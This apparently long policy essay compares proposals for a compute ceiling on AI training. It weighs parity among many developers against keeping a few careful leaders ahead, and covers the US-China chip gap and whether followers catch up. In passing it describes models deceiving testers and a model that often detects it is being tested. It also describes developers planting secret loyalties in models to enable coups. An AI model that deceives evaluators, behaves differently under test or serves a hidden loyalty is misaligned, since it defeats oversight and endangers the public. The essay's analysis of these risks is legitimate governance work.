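**Rivals can observe one another and respond.** A company might be able to hide a forbidden training run from a few overworked auditors. Under total transparency, though, it would have to anticipate every analysis that academics, competitors and members of the public might run on its records. Competitors also have a motive to report one another. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risk when they know one another's strength, but Plan A would also publish their methods, which would remove much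 of the lead they would be racing for.

This works only if the violation happens in a monitored data centre and leaves signs that outsiders can recognise. The authors also concede that companies might stop looking for faults in their own models, because they could no longer keep embarrassing results private. Rivals who detect a violation also need a way to respond. In Plan A, that is ultimately the threat to destroy chips, which does not depend on parity.

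**Customers and states have alternatives.** When many companies sell similarly capable models, they have to compete on something else, such as how faithfully the model serves its user. Kokotajlo compares published training records to the ingredient list on food packaging. Someone who suspects their country's AI of spreading propaganda could ask a foreign one.

A government that wants to spread propaganda can block foreign services, though. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that even in a free market, citizens can't opt out of public services that rely on a particular AI supplier, whereas a private firm may be able to switch. Open research can also limit real choice, because companies that follow the same published recipe may end up with models that share the same faults.

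**Coalitions can form against a defector.** This is a version of the balance-of-power claim that states combine to restrain any state that threatens to dominate. It holds only if the others would rather resist the defector than join it, can agree in time, and are together strong enough to restrain it.

Whether the other countries would be strong enough to restrain a defector depends on which country defects. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in late 2025 the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. If all models are equally good, compute determines how many copies each side can run. A coalition of every other country would have nearly six times China's compute if China defected, but only a third of America's if the United States did.

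The scenario partly accounts for this problem. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, and the United States could easily crush China. The plan would therefore limit AI-driven growth as well as AI capability. But it would also preserve some of the American lead in compute. The threat to its chips would then be the main restraint on the United States, and equal models would add little.

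The four claims vary in strength. The claim about small leads is fairly strong as long as the ceiling holds, and open records would probably make cheating harder in monitored data centres. The claim about coalitions is the weakest, at least for the country with the most chips.

### What middle powers would gain

Countries other than the United States and China have a separate reason to want parity. Abecassis and colleagues, who include researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argue that a country without its own frontier models must choose between dependency and weakness. If it relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, cut off its access, hold back the best features or build in foreign values. If it avoids those models, it falls behind economically and militarily.

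Abecassis and colleagues consider the cheaper options inadequate. Models whose weights anyone can download lag behind the best private ones, often have licences that forbid military use, and may no longer be released once governments judge them too dangerous. A country that backs its own national champion duplicates facilities that its neighbours are also paying for, and probably still falls behind. The researchers therefore propose that these countries build frontier models together, somewhat as European countries built Airbus.

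Most of a model's cost comes from developing it, however many people later use it, which makes sharing attractive. The partners could combine computing sites, including five planned in the EU with more than 100,000 AI chips each, and split the cost of expert-labelled data. They could also try to bring researchers home. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who have already left for American companies. As Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, the partnership would still depend largely on American chips.

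A compute ceiling would make their project much easier, although their argument doesn't rely on one. They project that the hardware and electricity for a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. A partnership that takes three years to organise would therefore face a cost thirteen times as high. If a ceiling had held training runs at their 2025 size, the cost would have stayed near $0.5 billion or, more probably, fallen as chips improved.

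The partnership could restrain the two leading states even if it never overtook them. Its members would have an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers and more weight in negotiations over AI rules. Abecassis and colleagues also expect that a group of states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to keep the technology from everyone else.

Plan A offers these countries less than the blueprint does. Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers with almost no vote, who would follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the new wealth. The bargain might be generous, but it would still leave them dependent. Kokotajlo hopes that every country with a significant AI programme or part of the chip supply chain would join the consortium that runs the deal, but he admits that he and his co-authors have been vague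 about how much power each would have. Middle powers would have good reason to ask for their powers to be set out in writing, because dozens of near-frontier companies would not give them a voice if nearly all those companies answered to Washington or Beijing.

### Collusion among the participants

Kokotajlo concedes that parity alone might produce an oligarchy, such as a dozen chief executives and three presidents who get together. Critics of the plan argue that anyone strong enough to carry it out could also carry out a version that keeps the ceiling and inspections but drops the protections for outsiders. They expect the participants to make this change because all of the participants would gain from it.

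The main reply is total research transparency, which would let people who control no AIs see how the powerful train theirs and object before it was too late. This is a good defense against a secret agreement among companies, because dozens of them would struggle to hide a common purpose while publishing their training records, and any one of them could win customers by exposing the rest.

The reply is much weaker against governments. *AI 2040 transparency plan* makes an exception if the American and Chinese governments collude to keep secrets from the world. This exception is large because their auditors would be responsible for the records. The two governments would also decide together who may buy AI chips, which only a few companies can design and a few factories can make. They could shut everyone else out by agreeing with each other, however many companies were at the frontier.

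Defenders of the plan also reply that concentration comes in degrees, and that control by several governments would be far better than one global dictator. This seems right, because governments with opposed interests may quarrel and at least some of them would answer to voters. But shared control gives outsiders no protection if the governments sharing it agree. A third group of states with its own models and chips would protect outsiders better, since there would be another party to persuade and another source of supply. The middle-power blueprint would provide the models, but it would not provide the chips soon.

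### Disputes without a procedure

Under a moving ceiling, governments would repeatedly have to make contentious decisions, such as when to raise the limit, which research to forbid and whether a new method is safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan includes no procedure for making them. It cites a passage of the scenario in which the two leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China's president agrees to ban a training practice if the United States does too. In the end, countries ban whatever a majority of them considers unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

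Agreements between states usually limit how the parties may pressure each other. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, have a system for settling disputes. Plan A has few steps between an argument and the destruction of chips on which both economies depend, and a government might refuse to sign for that reason. Parity makes the problem harder, because neither side can decide a dispute alone and neither would be happy to give other countries the deciding vote.

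A co-author of the plan has replied that the group debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better design, and considers even this loose arrangement clearly better than the present situation. The last claim is plausible, but it doesn't show that either government would sign the deal or that the deal would survive its first serious quarrel.

Another answer comes from Kokotajlo, who expects the deal to resemble the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War more than a treaty that the parties sign and then implement separately. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact and settle problems as they arose, even while spying on each other. The wartime alliance shows that deeply suspicious states can work together without detailed rules, but those two states were already at war with a common enemy. Their alliance also lasted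 only about four years, while Plan A would have to last eleven.

The gap looks at least partly fixable. The two governments could agree at the outset that the ceiling stays where it is until both consent to raise it. A disagreement would then delay progress rather than threaten the whole deal, and Kokotajlo already accepts that the pause may last until the safety problems are solved. This rule would not settle accusations of cheating, for which there is no safe default. The objection therefore succeeds against the current plan but doesn't show that parity is unworkable.

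### Concentration within each country

The United States and China could be evenly matched while one person controlled the AIs in each country. People who study AI-enabled coups worry about this because a leader who seizes power has always needed soldiers and officials willing to obey, and AIs that did the work of both would remove that need. Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence would be useful in any power struggle, unlike nuclear weapons, which are of little use to a president in a domestic one.

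One route to such a coup is a secret loyalty, where a developer trains a model to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. In the comment *Total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, warns that governments and armed forces may come to depend on such models. A president could also order developers to make their AIs loyal to him in a constitutional crisis, and forbid them to tell anyone.

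Parity and openness would help protect against secret loyalties in AI models. An army that buys from several independent companies is less exposed to a hidden loyalty in any one model. Plan A would also have AIs from different companies and countries watch one another's work. Published training records would make a secret loyalty harder to create, and because Chinese and American monitors would track training in each other's countries, neither government could easily conceal one alone. This is probably Plan A's most successful reply.

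It works less well against a leader who acts openly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that public knowledge would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. He would add payments to every citizen from the proceeds of AI, honest AI advisers for voters, and limits on the use of AI for mass persuasion. These measures might preserve the public's influence while a government was still gradually weakening courts and legislatures, but they would do little once a ruler had an obedient AI army. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* leaves open whether people should focus on the final power grab or on the gradual erosion of checks and balances that may precede it. Plan A seems better suited to countering the gradual erosion.

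A government could also end the parity within its borders by taking over the companies. Csaba Tóth, a reader commenting on the launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues, doubts that any government convinced of the dangers of superintelligence would leave it in private hands. He points out that the Defense Production Act already allows the American government to take drastic measures. If he is right, twenty equal companies in one country could quickly become a single state project. The plan might make a takeover easier, since the government would know where all the chips were and already have auditors on site.

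The same inspections could intrude on citizens' privacy. Developers would have to record AI use in dangerous fields, and customers who wanted a guarantee that nobody kept their data could use only models behind the frontier. Critics fear that a government could turn this into general surveillance, because so much of life would pass through AI. One author answers that surveillance would be worse under every other plan except a halt, and that Plan A would still work if much more AI use were private. The second answer is more useful because the governments could write that change into the deal.

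Most of these protections depend on open research, which may be the hardest part of the plan to achieve. The METR staff member calls it a very tall order, since governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited system based on independent auditors. If the alternative were nothing, Kokotajlo would be very happy with auditors who could verify what companies told them. But under such a system, followers would learn less from the leaders and catch up more slowly, and citizens would have to trust that neither the companies nor the government had corrupted the auditors.

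## The case for keeping a few leaders ahead

Some people would use a compute ceiling to keep one or a few careful developers months ahead of everyone else, so that those developers meet each new danger first and have time to deal with it. They disagree about who should lead. Some favor a few safety-minded companies, others the United States, and others an alliance of democracies.

A lead could still matter under a compute ceiling. If every developer stops at the same limit and the limit holds, nobody can race past a developer that spends a year on safety. But the limit may rise, better methods may make permitted models stronger, or someone may break the rule. In each case, one developer reaches a new level of capability first. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they will hold a model back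 when something looks wrong. If developers differ a lot in these respects, the risks depend on who reaches the new level first.

### What a lead buys

Suppose a leading developer finishes a model, and two weeks of tests show that it deceives its testers. Finding the cause and retraining take thirteen weeks, and retesting takes two more. In the last six weeks of this 23-week programme, the developer gives banks, hospitals and software companies access to the model so that they can repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything as good.

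With a six-month lead, the developer finishes about three weeks before its nearest rival has an equally strong model. With a one-month lead, the rival catches up when the leader has barely begun looking for the cause of the deception. The leader can then keep working for another 19 weeks while its rival sells a less carefully checked model, or it can release its own model with the fault still in it. Similarly, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more risk as its lead shrinks.

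The lead that matters is the one over the nearest developer that would not pause. If three careful companies are level and a careless one is six months behind, the three can pause together for most of those six months, but if the careless one is only a month behind, they can pause for a month at most.

The usable time may be much shorter than the nominal lead. Someone could steal the leader's model in the second week of that lead. The safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a good chance of theft if a company builds very powerful AI and then delays its release, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Followers can also gain by learning from a leader's published methods, proven ideas and model outputs. And if AI did most AI research and made it ten times as fast, a follower with the same tools would cover six months of ordinary progress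 in 18 days. A lead is therefore worth most when the leader has good security and a rule prevents rapid acceleration.

Giving defenders the strongest models first is the part of the argument that depends least on solving deep problems. In late 2026, three US government bodies and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, codes designed to withstand quantum computers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* that AI will make other discoveries of this sort without notice, and that some could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. But a six-week head start is enough to repair a web browser and not every hospital computer, so early access protects some defenders much better than others.

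A lead of a few months may not be enough to make the model itself safe. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In the example above, the developer knew what was wrong and how long the repair would take. If nobody knows how to fix the fault, a six-month lead only postpones the decision to release.

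### The American advantage in chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published in October by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a country's lead in chips matters more than its lead in models. He takes the safety case for slowing down as given and asks how much pacing, or slowing research while continuing to put AI to use, would weaken the United States in its rivalry with China. He concludes that the United States could pace and still keep a strong position, because its lead in research is a few months but its lead in compute is about nine to one and would take years to close.

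More compute speeds up research, with diminishing returns, by letting developers run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. A developer that was 1.9 times as fast could use up a six-month lead on safety work and regain it in a little under seven months, if its rival kept to the same pace and copied nothing.

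The United States could also match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest elsewhere. Suppose America has nine units of compute and China has one, half of which China spends on research. If one American developer matches that half unit, America has 8.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the armed forces, against China's 0.5, which is the 17 to 1 ratio in Parrack's analysis. He suggests that even at nine to one, the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. The 17 to 1 ratio assumes that only one American developer needs to match China's research. If four rival American companies each spent half a unit on research, seven units would remain and the ratio would be 14 to 1.

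Estimates of the underlying advantage vary. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at about ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of the total and China 12%, a little over six to one. Figures from Abecassis and colleagues imply five to one, which lowers the 17 in Parrack's calculation to 9. The conclusion holds under all of these estimates, though the lower ones leave a smaller margin.

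A developer that paces itself might even lose no time, because it could avoid setbacks like the failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled release that have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. OpenAI has had to notify more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. Slower research would also give American companies time to protect their secrets from foreign spies. Parrack argues that without this protection their lead is unreliable, because another state could copy most of it overnight.

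One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. This would hurt the United States most in research, where the comparison is between single projects. If three Chinese developers of equal size merged, an American company that had 3.5 times the compute of each would have about 1.2 times the compute of the merged developer, and its research would be only about 8% faster. But his figures imply that pooling would not change either country's total compute. The United States would still have far more AI at work, and its government could encourage its own companies to combine.

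Export controls might fail while the United States was holding back. The American advantage would then shrink whether or not anyone had paced, so this is partly an objection to relying on chips at all. But a country that had given up its research lead would have less to fall back on. Pacing therefore seems acceptable only while the government can track where the chips are going and can speed up again if they start getting past the controls.

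The remaining objection is that the United States might fall behind by accident. With most of the compute, it could catch up. Parrack suggests that it could set research spending at, say, twice China's, which by the square-root relation would make its research about 1.4 times as fast. It would then close a three-month gap in a little over seven months. This works only if the United States can survive being three months behind. Nine copies of a slightly weaker model can probably hold off one copy of a stronger one, but if AI progress were very fast, three months could make more than a slight difference.

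Parrack's argument partly undermines the case for keeping a lead in models. If numbers matter more than a few months' lead in capability, the United States could accept rivals having equally good models and still be far ahead, much as Plan A intends. RAND similarly attributes the American advantage more to wide deployment, the ability to try many approaches and a diverse group of companies than to any single model.

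### Ways to hold the gap

The most direct method would be a tiered limit, with a lower ceiling for followers than for leaders. The two ceilings can be closer than one might expect. Suppose the leaders' limit is fixed, everyone has equally good methods, and methods again become three times as efficient each year. Followers then stay six months behind if their limit is 58% of the leaders' (1 ÷ √3). If the leaders' ceiling also rises by 58% a year, the gap must be wider because leaders gain more in six months.

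| Gap to preserve | Followers' limit under a fixed ceiling | Followers' limit under a ceiling rising 58% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% of the leaders' | 88% |
| 6 months | 58% | 46% |
| 12 months | 33% | 21% |

These percentages depend on the assumption about methods. A follower that found a way to double its compute efficiency would erase a six-month gap under the fixed ceiling, and one that already lagged in methods would fall further behind than the regulator intended. The regulator would also have to decide who counted as a leader. Ranking developers by the size of their models would reward those that raced hardest before the rule took effect. A higher limit for developers that pass strict safety audits would make more sense, because the reason for wanting a leader is to make development more careful.

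Chip controls are less precise, but governments already use them. In a policy post about two possible versions of 2028, Anthropic recommends tighter export controls and action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. In the version Anthropic prefers, America has kept its compute advantage and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese companies exploit loopholes and catch up.

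Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines such controls with a way for other countries to qualify for chips. He proposes four institutions that build on one another. Each country would first regulate its own developers, requiring them to report very large training runs to the government in advance and, in time, to get approval for them. Only developers that accepted oversight could train potentially dangerous models. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, would then monitor whether countries applied common standards.

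A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce these standards by barring states without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. A registry would identify each chip, and auditors would track chips from owner to owner and check a random sample. Belfield thinks this is more practical than the nuclear equivalent. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

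The United States and its allies would also run a joint public-private project to train the most advanced models at very secure sites. It would start as a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single state. This is the fullest design for a deliberate lead. A country could get chips by regulating its developers properly, but that alone would not give it a place in the project.

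The design is poorly suited to a low ceiling. Belfield assumes that capability will keep requiring ever larger training runs, which by 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. At that price almost nobody could compete with the allied project. If a ceiling stopped everyone at 10^26 FLOP, a rival would need only about 29,000 of the chips described earlier for 100 days. The project's lead would then depend almost entirely on the chip agreement. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if better methods, or training spread across many sites, weakened the link between capability and huge data centres.

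### Whether leaders would spend the lead

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down. Some evidence suggests that companies will. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic has also barred each new frontier model from helping with capability research for its first 14 days. The company's six-week delay in training its next model would use up half of a three-month lead.

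Tech Trenches gives the delay little weight because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The company launched new models on 22 September and 9 November while calling for restraint. This doesn't show that the delay was false, and Anthropic had disclosed it in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But rivals and regulators cannot rely on a pause they cannot check.

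OpenAI's record is also mixed. The company paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). OpenAI's safety framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win OpenAI's customers, investors and researchers.

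A developer that believes only a leader can influence safety has another reason never to give up the lead. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic, including its remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and its abandonment of earlier commitments to stop unilaterally. Amodei answered with costly decisions of his own, such as the Mythos delay and his support for export controls. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that a company in second place can also encourage better practice across the industry. If he is right, a careful company gives up less by slowing down than it fears.

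Leaving the choice to companies is therefore the weakest way to run this plan. A regulator could make the higher limit conditional on developers giving up some of their lead, for instance through the waiting period Amodei proposes. Because every American developer would wait, none would fall behind another by waiting. But a 90-day wait could use up half of a six-month lead over China, so regulators couldn't impose one on every generation of models unless American research was faster or China also waited.

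### Building the lead on purpose

Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes the most disputed version, which he calls "plan C," in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Companies that take AI alignment seriously would first race to get as far ahead as possible. When AI was about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They would release it at the last moment before the others caught up.

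Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends the plan as a fallback. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might not agree, but thinks the more careful side would be wrong to withdraw while the less careful side carried on, just as a country that wants nuclear disarmament should not scrap its own weapons while its enemies keep theirs. According to the summary in thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the reasoning is that a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the futures that turn out well depend on having careful people at the leading companies, and pressing them to resign would weaken the fallback.

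Alexander has said that a really good version of the plan would have a more than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the debate, called it "extremely wild" to expect that a lead of six to twelve months would be enough to solve alignment. Alexander explained that he had started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of doom and lowered it because a really good version of the plan would go better than what he expects in real life. His figure therefore assumes favourable conditions and is little help in judging how likely the companies are to reach them.

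Buterin's objection is mainly moral. He borrows the idea of a symmetric weapon, one that works equally well for good and bad people, from Alexander's earlier writing. Violence is symmetric, whereas reasoned debate favours whoever is right. Racing to build powerful AI works for anyone with enough chips, and nearly everyone who does it believes they are the good side. Buterin sees little practical difference between plan C and open calls for American dominance, since in both, a small group accelerates because it trusts itself more than others. He holds this view with "medium confidence" and prefers methods that would still work well if everyone adopted them.

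The objection also applies in practice. If five companies each consider themselves the most careful and each tries to build a lead, all five speed up and perhaps none gets ahead. The dangerous model then arrives sooner, with no extra time to make it safe. The planned pause could also fail. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a conditional pause requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, which they rarely do. He prefers that one company stop capability research on its own terms, move its staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody follows. The company would risk a limited part of its lead and learn whether the others were willing to stop.

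Pace answers Alexander with a different analogy. In it, the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a militia plans to overthrow it first and then restore democracy. A government that could stop the cartels would hardly reward the militia. In Alexander's comparisons nobody can stop both sides, but in Pace's the government can. A state able to enforce a compute ceiling is closer to Pace's government, so it is easier to defend plan C where there is no ceiling than to use it to justify designing a ceiling with a gap.

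### Those left behind

If a rule holds states below the leaders and gives them very little in return, they have reason to smuggle chips, steal models or stay outside the agreement. India and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both tested nuclear weapons. A state that expected the lead to become decisive might sabotage the leader's data centres before that happened. The temptation grows with the size of the gap and with the state's belief that it is permanent. Belfield's offer of chips and shared benefits in exchange for regulation addresses both better than a flat prohibition, though it wouldn't satisfy a government that wanted equality with the United States.

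Lawfare doubts that the leaders could keep their advantage even with a determined effort, since weapons developed in one country have historically spread quickly to others able to build them. There is also no obvious point in AI development at which a temporary lead becomes a final victory. Six months of safety work may be worth having even if the lead then disappears, so this objection weakens the case for a gap less than it might seem to. But it is a serious problem for anyone who expects the leader to set the world's rules indefinitely.

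Keeping a few leaders ahead would also concentrate power by design. A leader that controlled the strongest models, and the chips that others needed to compete, could break its promises once nobody could object, and the same models might help a faction seize power at home. Smaller developers have a commercial version of this complaint. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most compute, capital and distribution. An allied project might restrain its members somewhat better than a single company could, because each government would have its own officials inside, but states outside the alliance would still have to trust it.

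Supporters of a lead also disagree about how it affects diplomacy. Anthropic thinks China would be most likely to discuss safety if America had kept its advantage. Lifland would pause American research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and kept racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Pausing first seems better suited to a rival that fears being left behind. But it would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree, and with a lead of only six to twelve months, the talks would have to move quickly.

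## Would followers really catch up?

All three positions assume that a compute ceiling would bring followers close to the leaders. This is plausible, because followers have stayed within a year or so of the leaders even while the leaders were advancing. But they kept up partly by using what they got from the leaders, and that supply may run out once the leaders stop advancing.

### How far behind the followers are

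Most published figures compare scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. On this index, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

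The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the four-month figure suggests the Chinese lag shrank in early 2026. It seems to have grown again since. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article also says the gap could reach nine months, but gives no source for that number.

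These lags usually measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present score, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains. A forecast of convergence needs the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present score, which is the same only if the follower improves as fast as the leader once did. Both figures also jump around, because companies release models weeks or months apart. Release dates also understate the lead. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, would add about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

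Comparisons in percentages look quite different. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the US-China gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Bloomberg Intelligence later reported a gap of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. The two reports must have used different tests, since 6% could not be a record low after 2.7%. By late 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 28% below the leader's 65, though the firm had just changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models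 behind.

### Scores can converge while abilities do not

The choice of scale can decide whether a gap appears to shrink or grow. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so the poorer developer's effective compute grows by a factor a each year, and the richer one's by a larger factor b. Let P(C) be the performance that effective compute C buys. The two developers converge on that measure if

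P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0

as the number of years t increases, for every starting level C₀ and every pair of growth rates.

Any measure with an upper limit passes this test. A score out of 100 cannot rise forever, so the richer developer nears the top first and the poorer one gets there later. A measure without a limit passes only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is very slow. The logarithm of b^t × C₀ is roughly t log b, and that of a^t × C₀ is roughly t log a, so their ratio settles at log b ÷ log a. Taking a second logarithm turns this fixed ratio into a fixed difference. A measure that grows as log log C therefore leaves a constant gap, and faster-growing measures leave a gap that lasts or widens.

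A follower can catch up with the leader in one use of an ability and still trail in another. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, which implies that a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute makes about 1.4 times as many errors. Suppose the leader gets 1% of steps wrong and the follower 1.4%. Half the time, the leader can finish a task of about 69 steps and the follower one of about 49. Now suppose both cut their errors a hundredfold. Their error rates on a single step then differ by only 0.004 percentage points, which hardly any test would detect, but the task lengths they can finish half the time are about 6,900 steps for the leader and 5,000 for the follower. A programmer who checks every step would find the models interchangeable, but one who wants to hand over a long project would have reason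 to prefer the leader's.

A compute ceiling removes the main cause of this divergence, because the leader's training compute stops growing. A follower that catches up in both compute and methods should match the leader on long tasks as well as short ones. A poorer developer would stay behind until chips became cheap enough for it to afford the largest permitted training run.

Convergence could still take a long time. On measures with an upper limit, the gap first widens and then narrows, so followers may fall further behind before they catch up. Secret methods would also slow them, although Fogelson and colleagues argue that some shared progress is enough for eventual convergence. Some abilities become dangerous once they reach a fixed level, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Followers would probably reach that level even without a ceiling.

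### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to 60-fold a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the low figure, which is based on pre-training. The high figures measure how much less compute is needed each year to match a benchmark score that an earlier model reached. At several levels of capability, such data give reductions of 16- to 26-fold a year.

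The low estimate is probably too low for a follower, because it leaves out later stages of training and the gains from copying stronger models. The high estimates include those gains but also some false progress, because developers tune their models to popular tests and test questions end up in training data. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained in step-by-step reasoning, which raises their scores on many benchmarks.

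A developer that bought no more chips could match a model trained with ten times its compute in 2.1 years if methods improved threefold a year, in ten months at 16-fold, and in less than seven months at 60-fold. But the higher rates apply to capability levels that somebody has already reached, so they are a poor guide to how fast a follower would improve after catching up, or how fast a leader would improve at the ceiling.

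A ceiling might also slow the discovery of better methods, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett, of MIRI, studied 36 pre-training innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with published weights. He used the original papers to estimate the total FLOP used in each innovation's experiments and the power of the hardware. The transformer's experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Nine innovations used almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, but one of these needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

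He then counted how many of the innovations researchers could have made under a compute cap. They could have made about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and also about half with no more than eight H100s. Both caps are far stricter than a ceiling of 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP on a single training run, which would leave room for many experiments.

Half the innovations may not account for half the progress, because the count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer. It also leaves out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and secret work at closed companies. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would probably run smaller experiments and abandon poor ideas sooner. Among innovations that need significant compute, the amount used has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and on this trend the median would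 reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Barnett thinks caps around that level might slow progress. A ceiling on training runs alone probably wouldn't do so, which helps explain why MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research too.

### How many models would reach the limit

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives some idea of how many models could be near the compute frontier. Kumar and Manning expect the world's total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and they assign 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They divide this share among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90% of training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a range for each year.

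| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| All above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| All above 10^27 FLOP by the end of the year | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

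The figures are medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The number above each fixed threshold grows quickly because training runs of every size get larger. The number near the largest run stays at about 15 a year because the largest run grows too, and smaller developers have to scale up just as fast to stay within a factor of ten of it. Part of the contrast comes from the counting, since the fixed thresholds include every model so far and the last row includes only new ones. But the growth is not just a result of the counting, since the median count above 10^25 FLOP rises by 48 between 2027 and 2028.

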